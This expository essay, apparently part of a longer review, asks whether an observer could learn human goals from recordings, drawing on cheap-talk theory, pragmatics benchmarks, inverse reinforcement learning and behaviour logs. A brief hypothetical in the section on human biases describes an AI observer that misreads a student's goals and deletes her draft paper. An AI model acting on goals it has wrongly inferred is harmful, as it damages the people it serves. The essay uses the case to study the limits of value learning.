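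*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version, which a storm warning can illustrate. Suppose a storm's severity is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Listeners want their level of preparation to equal the severity, and the forecaster wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the level it wants and the level listeners choose.

If listeners believed exact figures, the forecaster would announce 0.5 for a storm of 0.4. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.1, the forecaster would add more to compensate, and the figures would become meaningless. But the forecaster can be honest in vaguer terms, by calling storms below 0.3 "minor" and the rest "major". Listeners then prepare for the average storm of each kind, which is 0.15 or 0.65. For a storm of exactly 0.3, the forecaster would like preparations of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from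 both averages, so the two words suit the forecaster equally well. The forecaster prefers "minor" for any weaker storm and "major" for any stronger one.

No system of three warnings would work with a bias of 0.1. A bias of 0.05 allows three warnings and a bias of 0.01 allows seven, but with a bias of 0.25 or more the forecaster can't tell listeners anything they should believe. There is also always an equilibrium in which the audience ignores the forecaster, who then has no reason to choose words carefully. When a sender's interests are completely opposed to the audience's, the audience can do no better than ignore the sender.

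An eavesdropper gets the same vague message as everyone else. With a bias of 0.1, each warning carries about 0.88 bits. A superintelligence that had heard ten thousand of them would know exactly what "major" meant, but it could not tell from the word alone whether tonight's storm was a 0.4 or a 0.9. It would need other evidence about the storm.

The theory also suggests which broadcasts an observer should trust. Complete honesty is an equilibrium when the sender and receiver have the same interests, as when a pilot and an air traffic controller both want the plane to land safely. Rivals can also sometimes keep each other honest. Wolitzky describes a case in which the audience responds to any disagreement between two senders by doing something both would hate, so each has a reason to tell the truth.

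Even a seller who cares only about making a sale can truthfully reveal which of two goods is better. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer wants at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of walking away, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer will purchase half the time without advice, and two thirds of the time if the seller honestly says which good is better. The seller has no reason to lie, because both goods earn the same profit. A shop assistant's advice on which of two kettles to buy may therefore be more informative than their advice on whether to buy one at all.

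*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with the opposite extreme, in which the audience can verify every claim, so speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie. Football results are close to that extreme, since thousands of people were at the match. A minister's account of a private meeting is closer to cheap talk, because an observer might be unable to check it until someone publishes their memoirs thirty years later.

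### Teachers and people who are just walking

People sometimes act to show an observer what they want, as the woman did for her robot when she made a detour to the fishmonger. An observer of old recordings will often not know whether someone was teaching or going about their business. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which is safer to assume.

In one example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a woman keep to the pavement. If she was just walking, she would have used the pavement half the time even if the grass was allowed. A robot that started with even odds should now put the probability that the grass is forbidden at 0.67. If she was teaching and the grass was allowed, she would have walked on it to show this, so the robot can be certain that it is forbidden. A robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary walking will be less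 sure than it should be, and one that makes the opposite mistake may become certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan proved that when a person and a robot share the same payoff, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is at least as bad as taking a teacher literally. A robot that reads people literally does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because teaching, by their definition, does no worse than ordinary behaviour with such a robot. With an ordinary person, reading literally does at least as well as assuming the person is teaching, because it is the best response to ordinary behaviour. However, an observer that knew it was watching a teacher should in theory do better by assuming so than by reading the teacher literally.

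In practice, even that advantage disappeared. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or lost them points. Some participants knew that another person would learn from their route. A program that assumed people were teaching was slightly worse at inferring which colours were safe than one that assumed ordinary behaviour, even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that only 70 per cent of those trying to teach fitted the model of teaching better than the model of ordinary behaviour, but simulations suggested that this explained only part of the problem.

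The model of teaching had nevertheless predicted these people's behavior better. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how a model that predicts better can lead to worse inferences. Adapted to television, the example has nine clips, three from advertisements and six from the news. Two of the advertisements have jingles and one shows a person talking. Two of the news clips show a person talking and four show maps. Model A has these proportions right. Model B wrongly has a person talking in two thirds of news clips, so it predicts the clips less well. But if the observer assumes that news and advertisements are equally common, it can't tell from A which kind a talking clip is, while B gives news a probability of 0.67. That is correct, since two of the three talking clips are news. B's mistake happens to cancel the observer's mistake about how common news is. An observer that judged theories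 of human purposes only by how well they predicted broadcasts would therefore sometimes choose one that gives worse inferences about purpose.

The "literal" robot assumes that people act to get what they want, not that what they say is true. The proof also requires both sides to benefit when the robot learns the right answer, but advertisers often benefit when it learns the wrong one.

### How well language models infer purposes

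Researchers usually use multiple-choice questions to test whether AI models understand implied meaning. In an item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex performed at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The expected answer is that the performance was dull. The wrong answers include the literal one, that Alex sang a song, and the suggestion that Betsy is in love with Alex.

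Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models 1,886 questions in English and Chinese about irony, deceit, humour, indirect requests and other kinds of implied meaning. Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. Some questions were specially written, and others were based on existing dialogue, some of it from two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of the models. In English it correctly answered 97 per cent of the specially written questions, including every one about deceit, and 86 per cent of those based on existing dialogue.

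| Questions from television comedies (per cent correct) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native speakers | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, English | 78 | 66 | 27 |
| Irony, English | 95 | 85 | 48 |
| Breaking a conversational rule to imply something, English | 87 | 79 | 47 |
| Humour, Chinese | 85 | 67 | 10 |
| Irony, Chinese | 95 | 90 | 35 |
| Breaking a conversational rule to imply something, Chinese | 90 | 91 | 23 |

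Gemini did about as well as people or better. Its humour scores may overstate its ability, because the right answer was the original punchline and the English scripts are available online, although the researchers changed the characters' names. Most of the other models did worse than the native speakers. Their most common mistake was taking a remark literally, which *DRInQ* (2026) describes as a consistent finding across tests of this kind.

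Models are much worse at spotting real lies from the words alone. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 programs that classify statements as true or deceptive. They averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy when half the statements were deceptive. Large language models did no better than much simpler methods, and programs did worse on data from a new source. When nine tenths of the statements were of one kind, average accuracy was 83.6 per cent, lower than the 90 per cent a program would score by always giving the more common answer.

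Questions about deceit in PILAPS are easier because a short story explains the situation. A program that judges hotel reviews has no such story, and often nobody knows which reviews are fake. Only about an eighth of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. This uncertainty also makes some good results hard to interpret. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) mentions a study in which AI was barely better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80 per cent accurate on real trials. Researchers often use the court's decision to determine who lied in a trial, so a program may score well by agreeing with the court. An observer of broadcasts would have an advantage over these programs because it could wait to see whether the minister resigned.

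Gemini's scores show that a machine can learn to recognise human purposes, but they are weak evidence that an outsider could do so from recordings. Gemini learned from text that includes explanations of jokes, accusations of sarcasm and textbooks on implied meaning. Such models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, which a passive observer would never receive. The probe would hear many of the same explanations, but would first have to recognise them as explanations.

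A model's background also seems to matter. The four models from mainly English-speaking developers averaged 66 per cent in English and 56 per cent in Chinese, while the four from Chinese developers averaged 67 per cent in English and 71 per cent in Chinese. Cao and colleagues think the mixture of languages in the training data may be responsible, though with so few models they can't rule out other differences. An alien observer would be much further from both languages than the first four models are from Chinese. It also wouldn't have a list of four possible meanings to choose from. It would have to work out for itself that Betsy was avoiding an unkind answer, which might not occur to a mind that had never had to spare a friend's feelings.

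## What must be assumed about human error, and where could the assumption come from?

A man buys twenty cigarettes every morning and tells his wife every evening that he wants to stop. He may want to stop and keep giving in, in which case the purchases are mistakes. Or he may want to keep smoking and be lying to her to avoid an argument. Either explanation, given enough detail, predicts every purchase and remark.

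To choose between them, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which settles what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. If the observer assumes that people want what they say they want, the man is a reluctant smoker. Economists have often used the opposite rule, called revealed preference, which assumes that people want whatever they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that people who miss a goal within their reach did not necessarily want to miss it.

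In the notation of inverse planning, the observer has to calculate

P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(behaviour | goal, planner) × P(planner)

where the sum runs over every planner, or way of turning goals into actions, that the man might have. P(planner) is the probability the observer gives each one before it sees what he does. Without those probabilities the left side has no value, and Bayes' rule has nothing to work on. People who expect a superintelligence to learn our goals from recordings therefore have to explain where P(planner) would come from.

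### Assuming that people make sense

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. They imagined a "radical interpreter" who starts with no knowledge of what a person believes, wants or means. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the interpreter must work out meanings and beliefs together. If someone calls emeralds "blue", for example, she may use the word to mean green, or she may be wrong about emeralds. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should read people in a way that makes their beliefs sensible and mostly true, though according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought either reading of the emerald remark was acceptable.

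Lewis's version also covers desires. The interpreter should assume that people believe and want what they ought to, and that their beliefs and desires give them good reasons for what they do. This rules out interpreting the woman who brings home a loaf every morning as someone who hates bread. It helps less with the smoker, because he is being unreasonable either in what he buys or in what he tells his wife.

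Lewis's version also depends on who is interpreting. In practice, interpreters judge what people "ought" to want mostly by what they want themselves, with allowances for people's circumstances. A human interpreter who enjoys comfort and fears cancer would begin with a fair idea of the smoker's desires, but a superintelligence without a human body might not.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, argue that even a perfectly rational person's choices would leave beliefs and desires open. Davidson and Lewis both relied on a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which derives probabilities and values from a person's preferences between possible pieces of news. But those preferences fix only the product of probability and value. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* gives a recipe for changing both. If a future has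 probability C and value V, then for a suitable constant *k* the preferences fit equally well with

C′ = C(1 + kV) and V′ = V(1 + k) / (1 + kV).

Suppose the smoker sees three possible futures, and a future with a value of 0 is as good as he expects overall. With k = 0.5, the recipe turns the first account below into the second.

| Future | Probability, first account | Value, first account | Probability, second account | Value, second account |
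|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Something in between | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Serious illness | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.75 |

Under both accounts, he ranks every piece of news about his future in the same order, so we cannot tell from his choices which account is true. In the first, he thinks illness is more likely than good health, while in the second he thinks it is less likely but dreads it almost twice as much. Someone deciding whether he needed a health warning would want to know which account is true.

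Decision theorists have found ways to remove this ambiguity, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps an interpreter who starts from nothing. Leonard Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities, but it requires people to have preferences about impossible acts, such as one with the same outcome whether or not a meteorite kills everybody. A second theory adds preferences between conditional statements like "if it's chicken, there will be white wine", but no choice would reveal those preferences. A third assumes the interpreter already knows which of two things a person thinks more likely, although the interpreter was supposed to find that out.

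They argue against the claim that physical facts about behaviour logically settle what people believe and want. Logical proof is a high standard. An observer that heard the smoker say "I'll probably get ill" would still have good evidence for the first account, provided it understood him and could trust him.

### Listing people's mistakes

Under the principle of charity, we assume that people are mostly sensible, but this doesn't tell us where they go wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) therefore built two specific failings into inverse planning, false belief and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward *d* days away at 1/(1 + *kd*) of its immediate value, for some constant *k*. Such a person may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, because a one-day delay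 matters less when both rewards are far off.

The same formula can explain the smoker without assuming that he lies to his wife or chooses at random. Suppose a day's cigarettes give him 10 units of pleasure at once and 18 units of harm a day later, and that k = 1. In the morning, the pleasure counts in full and the harm counts for half, so smoking is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and he buys a packet. The evening before, the pleasure was a day away and the harm two days away, so smoking was worth 10/2 − 18/3 = −1 and he sincerely meant to stop.

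Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted values as what a person really prefers. On that view, the smoker wants to stop, because 18 is more than 10. But he could also be described as caring more about today than tomorrow and making no mistake. Both descriptions use the same formula and predict the same purchases, so treating the discount as an error is a normative assumption.

In one of their experiments, 50 people saw an imaginary person choose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. The person took a long detour to the café, apparently to avoid walking past the doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants agreed. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. A model without hyperbolic discounting favoured the doughnuts. In another experiment, 120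 people who already knew that the person liked the café rated temptation the best explanation.

These experiments compare the model with human opinion, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard. The list of failings also came from human opinion. An alien observer could find descriptions of hyperbolic discounting in broadcast psychology lectures, but it would then be relying on human judgements about which behaviour is a mistake.

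A list of failings can also leave out the one that matters. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people often do. An observer that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

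### Learning the mistakes from behaviour

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid the list by having a program learn how people plan from examples, but they still needed assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This still allows the mirror image, in which the person skilfully pursues the opposite of what they want. So they tried adding a second assumption, either that the person plans nearly perfectly or that the observer already knows the person's goals in some situations.

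Shah and colleagues tested the method on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, or were over- or underconfident. Each type also had a version that made random slips. The program inferred the rewards from how the simulated people moved, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on the inferred rewards.

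| What the program assumed | Reward collected, average over all types (per cent) | Moves of a perfect planner predicted correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67 | 61 |
| People are noisily rational | 80 | 60 |
| It can learn how they plan, knowing their goals in some grids | 90 | 62 |
| It can learn how they plan, starting from near-perfect planning | 86 | 64 |
| It can learn how they plan, with no such start | 3 | 72 |

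The program in the last row predicted moves best but was almost useless at inferring what anyone wanted. This is a small example of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it occurred in a simple world with 8,000 examples to learn from.

The other two learning methods did well, but they were limited by the imprecise neural network that the program used to imitate planning. After watching perfect planners, the program could obtain 98 per cent of the reward with an exact model of a perfect planner, compared with 86 or 87 per cent with the network. But although the exact model still did well with most types of biased planner when they made no random slips, it obtained only 9 per cent with some of those that did. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for now, a system would need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

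An observer of television might be able to use the assumption about known goals. If it assumes that chess players are trying to win, it can learn from their games which mistakes people make. It would still need that assumption, and what it learns from chess may not apply to very different choices, such as buying cigarettes. Shah and colleagues themselves think that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

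### What a wrong assumption costs

A rough account of human error may not be enough for an observer to infer human goals, because slightly wrong assumptions can lead to very wrong goals. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. If the observer is wrong by any amount about how much people discount the future, the distance between the inferred goals and the true ones can reach 0.5, which means that the two are nearly unrelated. The same is true if it is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes.

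The man with toothache shows how this can happen. Suppose his behaviour reveals that going to the dentist is worth 4 more to him than staying at home, and the observer believes he values tomorrow at 0.90 of today. One reward function that fits gives him 904 for sitting in the dentist's chair and −1,000 for the day without pain, since 904 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 4. If he values tomorrow at 0.91, these rewards make going to the dentist worth 6 less than staying at home, since 904 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −6. An assistant that learned these rewards and then used the correct value of 0.91 would keep him at home.

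The theorem relies on extreme cases, such as valuing a day without pain at −1,000, which few people do. Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is kept. To do this, the observer would already need to know something about human goals.

Small errors in observing behaviour can matter too. If a woman slightly prefers the bakery to the post office and chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, an observer that records 49.75 per cent will get her preference backwards. But an observer that assumes people are noisily rational can misjudge how reliable they are and still rank their options correctly, provided they are in fact more likely to choose better options than worse ones.

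A newer method needs less detail about people's errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keep only the reward functions under which everyone stays within their limit. Suppose a smoker and an abstainer have the same goals, and smoking is worth *x* to each of them and abstaining 1 − *x*. If the smoker falls short by at most 0.2, then (1 − *x*) − *x* ≤ 0.2, so *x* is at least 0.4. If the abstainer falls short by at most 0.4, *x* is at most 0.7.

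Observing more people can only narrow the range of possible goals. Kim and colleagues prove that enough sufficiently varied people can reveal the right goals even if none of them behaves almost perfectly. In some cases, their method can get arbitrarily close to the truth while two standard methods remain wrong by a fixed amount.

But someone has to supply the limits and get them right. If the smoker could be falling short by 0.8, *x* could be as low as 0.1, and both people might be much better off without cigarettes. The method's conclusion about what people want depends on a judgement about how badly they can go wrong, and that judgement is what people disagree about in the case of smokers.

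An observer that knows how people err can learn more from their errors than from perfect behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone has to pass close to a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal their preference, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they want.

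Uncertainty can help in a similar way, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies yes-or-no decisions that can go wrong in either direction. A doctor who is always sure whether a patient is ill will treat only the ill, whatever she thinks of each mistake, so her choices don't reveal how she weighs them. If she is often unsure, and treats everyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of being ill, she evidently considers a missed illness four times as bad as needless treatment. The paper proves that an observer can sometimes recover such a trade-off exactly even when the person decides imperfectly. The observer must still assume that the doctor regards both outcomes as mistakes.

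### Regret, apology and blame

People constantly judge their own and each other's behaviour, and our broadcasts contain many of these judgements. People apologise, accuse each other of weakness, and tell interviewers what they wish they had done. The smoker calls his own purchases mistakes every evening. An observer that accepted such judgements would not need its own theory of human error.

To accept such remarks, the observer must assume that people mean what they say. Lewis made this one of his conditions for interpreting anyone. His principle of truthfulness holds that people are willing to assert only what they think is very probably true. But the smoker's sincerity is in question. The observer would use his remark to find out what he wants, but it would need to know what he wants to tell whether the remark is sincere.

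The observer could look for other evidence. A man who buys nicotine patches, avoids the tobacconist's street and gives his wife his bank card is probably not saying he wants to quit just to keep the peace. These acts are persuasive because they inconvenience him, like the long walk around the doughnut shop. But they count as evidence only if he is rational enough not to inconvenience himself for nothing. The assumptions of rationality and truthfulness can support each other, but the observer has to start with some confidence in at least one of them.

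A superintelligence might check what people say about the weather or football scores. If they turn out to be mostly truthful, it could guess that they are mostly truthful about their wishes too. That guess is reasonable, but no recording can confirm it, because nobody can look up a wish as they can a football score. People may also be honest but wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people have blind spots about their own biases, so an observer that relied only on people admitting their mistakes would miss the ones they don't notice.

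### Evolution, brains and fellow feeling

An observer could also use human evolution to predict which errors people make before it had watched anybody. Some researchers explain apparent biases as shortcuts that made sense for a brain with limited time and energy in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that deriving errors this way seems extremely difficult in practice, and that the approach treats evolution's goals as human goals. Evolution might explain why the smoker finds a quick reward hard to resist, but not whether he would rather be free of the urge.

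Looking inside the brain is more promising, because two people can behave identically for different reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, who stays in a hand of poker either to win money or to charm Bob by losing to him, and write a short program for each motive. The first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if the chance is above a half. The second estimates it from how confident Bob seems and stays in if it is below a half. Both programs make the same move, but anyone who read them could tell which motive each one represents.

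That works only if the label "chance of winning" in the program means what it appears to mean, and brains have no built-in labels. Scientists have labeled parts of the brain, and a superintelligence could learn those labels from documentaries. But if one process in the smoker's brain drove him to the shop and another produced his regret, a superintelligence could not tell from an anatomical description which was his real desire.

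People rarely need any of this to understand a smoker, because most of them have also done something they had decided not to do, such as eating a biscuit. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that our ancestors learned to predict each other by using their own brains as templates. This would explain why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no human body and did not start with a humanlike brain, so it would have to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself.

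The suggestion is speculative, but it would answer Armstrong and Mindermann's question of how people come to share normative assumptions that they cannot learn from observation. People would share them because their brains are similar. An alien observer would lack this advantage at first, but in principle it could build a detailed model of a human mind, use that as a template instead of its own, and ask the model questions.

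### Predicting what people would say

This suggests the strongest reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. Their imaginary observer could predict how the smoker would answer if someone explained the medical evidence, gave him a quiet week to think and asked whether he wanted help to stop. If he would say yes, and would still say yes a year later, a friend would probably need to know nothing more. The smoker himself would separate his wants from his mistakes, so the observer would not have to.

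The reply does not refute the proof, because it relies on a normative assumption that people's goals are whatever they would say they were after careful reflection. But this assumption takes one sentence to state, and the observer's predictions would fill in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann think a sensible account of human goals needs extra information. If the reply is right, that information might be little more than an instruction about which predictions to consult.

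They answer that people's verdicts on themselves are not stable enough. Their evidence about culture, argument and the order of survey questions indicates that what someone calls rational or valuable depends partly on when and how he is asked. The smoker might say yes to "Do you want to be free of cigarettes?" and no to "Do you want to give up one of your few pleasures?" An observer could predict both answers perfectly and still not know which to act on. A week of reflection among doctors might also end differently from a week among friends who smoke. Any definition of "careful reflection" therefore has to specify the company, the questions and their order, and each choice adds back some of the information that the short assumption seemed to make unnecessary.

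History can change verdicts even more than wording. *Human Values Are Contingent* argues that the belief that all people are equal before God played a large part in ending most slavery, and that people might not have reached the same moral view without it. If so, reflection that began in another century or religion could reach different moral conclusions. The paper also gives an example of agreement. Once it was clear that leaded petrol damaged children's brains, legislators who disagreed about how far governments should control business could agree that they didn't want that damage.

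The reply therefore works better for some goals than for others. The smoker would almost never say that he wanted lung cancer, however the question was worded, whoever he was with and whatever century he lived in, so an observer could be confident that he didn't want it without choosing between methods of reflection. Whether he would rather have the cigarettes and accept the risk may depend on the method. If it does, the observer could predict his answer under each method well, but no recording would show which answer to use.

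## What do logs of human behaviour teach about human values?

Technology companies work on a smaller version of the probe's problem. They work out what people want from logs, which are stored records of what people did or said, such as trips, clicks and conversations. Unlike the probe, they employ human engineers and can ask their users whether the conclusions are right.

### Where people drive

Google Maps has the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Google researchers tried to recommend the routes travellers prefer, which depend on things like hills, safety and scenery as well as time. They treated each stretch of road as a situation and each turn as an action. Their program learned from 110 million trips, and its reward function had 360 million adjustable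 numbers, including one for every stretch of road.

To test the program, the researchers counted how often its recommended route exactly matched the one a driver took on a different date. The existing method chose the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for nuisances such as U-turns and unpaved roads, and matched 43 per cent of car trips worldwide. The new program matched 50 per cent, a relative improvement of 16 per cent. When its route didn't match the car driver's, the difference was often slight. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested in fewer places, the relative improvement was 24 per cent.

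The researchers also compared assumptions about how drivers choose routes, using nine test cities. Programs that assumed drivers always take the route they like best matched at most 48.5 per cent of car trips. A program that assumed drivers are noisily rational matched 50.1 per cent. The best program, which matched 50.3 per cent, assumed that drivers consider every route for the next ten stretches of road and only the best route after that. The choice of planner mattered a great deal for the smoker, but here it changed the match rate by less than two percentage points.

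Route finding suits this method unusually well. Drivers type in their destination, so the program doesn't have to infer their main goal. Their options are the roads on a map. Researchers can check the program's predictions against trips from other days, and they don't have to judge whether drivers should want to go where they are going.

Even so, the learned rewards are not a reliable guide to what drivers want. Google's map wrongly listed a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway because the detour was long and narrow, and the program accounted for this by giving the gated stretch a large reward. This improved the recommendations, but anyone who read the rewards as desires would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham especially like going through that gate.

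Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward function can absorb the effects of recording errors, congestion and missing options as if they were preferences. A program that reproduces people's routes may therefore mispredict how they would respond to a toll or a closed road.

### What keeps people watching

A party guest eats a whole bowl of crisps, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may want more, or may hope someone takes the bowl away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms face the same problem. Even a platform run solely for its users' happiness could make them worse off if it assumed that people want whatever they use most.

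In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Suppose the user is watching videos. After each one, the reflective side wants another with probability *q*. The videos it wants are worth *v* each on average, and every video costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive side simply reacts. With probability *p*, a video hooks it and the user watches the next one regardless. On average,

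videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the videos the user wanted and the second covers those they watched after losing interest. Suppose *v* is 4 and *W* is 1 for two users, Anna and Ben. Anna has a long attention span and fair self-control, while Ben soon loses interest but finds it hard to stop.

| | Anna (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | Ben (q = 0.5, p = 0.8) |
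|---|---|---|
| Videos wanted | 5 | 2 |
| Further videos watched | 1 | 4 |
| Total watched | 6 | 6 |
| Net benefit | 14 | 2 |

Anna gets seven times as much out of the platform as Ben, but a log of how long they watch would look the same. Exchanging *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged, so we could not tell the two apart even with a million sessions.

Suppose the platform finds more gripping videos for Ben. If *p* rises to 0.85, his average session grows to 7.7 videos and his benefit falls to 0.3. At 0.86 the benefit would be negative, and in the model he would stop visiting. In the platform's data, his use would climb steadily and then drop to zero. A video can be both harder to turn off and more enjoyable, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that gripping videos are always bad. Their assumption that the reflective side's wishes are what the person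 really wants is normative, much like the one Evans and colleagues made about temptation.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found a gap between what people engage with on Twitter and what they say they want. The study recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured tweets it predicted people would engage with, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

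Overall, people liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than those in the newest-first list, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). But they liked the ranking's political tweets less than the newest-first list's, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranking's were also much angrier. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranking, so it was a success by that measure.

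The gap for political tweets is small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. But the gap is in the direction we would expect from the story of Ben. An angry reply counts as engagement, even from someone who wishes they had never seen the tweet.

### What people tell chatbots

People seldom talk to chatbots about their values, even though a conversation, unlike a click, lets them say what they want. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Users asked for advice in only 92 of them. This count is deliberately conservative, as it would miss a dilemma that someone revealed while asking for help with an email or mentioned later in the conversation.

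*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is a study of a much larger sample by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. The study began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that were not mainly factual. Claude then listed the values expressed in each conversation, including 2,483 different values expressed by users. To protect privacy, it counted a user's value only if the user had stated it outright. For example, if a user choosing between a resort and a campsite said that a family reunion should strengthen family bonds, Claude would list "family bonds". It would not infer from a remark about prices that the user wanted poorer relatives to be able to come.

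By this rule, 54.9 per cent of the conversations contained no human values. But when Claude had to classify how it had responded to users' values, it found such values in 64.3 per cent, so the result evidently depends on how one looks for them.

Authenticity was the most common human value, appearing in 3.8 per cent of the conversations, followed by efficiency and clarity. It came up most often when people wanted marketing copy, fiction or help with their careers. Many of them may just have wanted text that sounded authentic, which is weak evidence of how they want to live.

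Human reviewers judged that the values Claude extracted represented the conversations accurately 98.8 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that Claude read the conversations correctly, but it isn't evidence that the users would name the same values at home. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that conversations alone can't fully determine anyone's underlying values.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) compared values inferred from people's chats with their own survey answers. Twenty participants chatted with a friendly bot called Day for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. They also completed a standard survey, which uses 57 questions on a six-point scale to measure 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model read each person's chats and predicted their answers. It was exactly right 30.1 per cent of the time and within one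 point 63.6 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have been within one point between a third and a half of the time, so the chats made the predictions somewhat more accurate.

The model mistakenly decided that one participant cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap kebab. It gave another a low score for caring about national security because the subject had never come up. He had given himself a high score, but began to doubt it after reading the model's explanation. His self-rating was therefore an unreliable check on the model's score, because a fluent explanation could change it.

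When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75 per cent preferred the one based on their own survey answers. The rest preferred the model's chart, some because they had misread survey questions. One woman had rated herself high on caring about nature, while the model rated her low. She thought the difference was fair because she cared but wasn't doing much about it.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched chat logs for signs of feedback on the chatbot's answers, such as a user asking for clarification. Such feedback is a narrower target than values. Training a model on what these users said improved its answers to short questions, but not to longer and more complex ones.

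Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots 1,336 questions. A program predicted which answers people preferred with 64 per cent accuracy when it used these recordings, compared with 55 per cent from the text alone. The recordings evidently contain information about preferences that the text doesn't, though a long look could mean either interest or confusion.

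### What the logs leave out

A log may omit the reason for a choice. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, an observer might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

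Their method estimates how much information could be missing. It first finds the reward function that best explains the doctors' choices from the recorded facts. It then keeps that function fixed and finds the smallest adjustments for each patient that would make the choices look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the log lacks something important. In experiments with simulated tasks, the adjustments grew as more information was missing, and leaving out unimportant facts had little effect. Benac and colleagues also applied the method to intensive care records.

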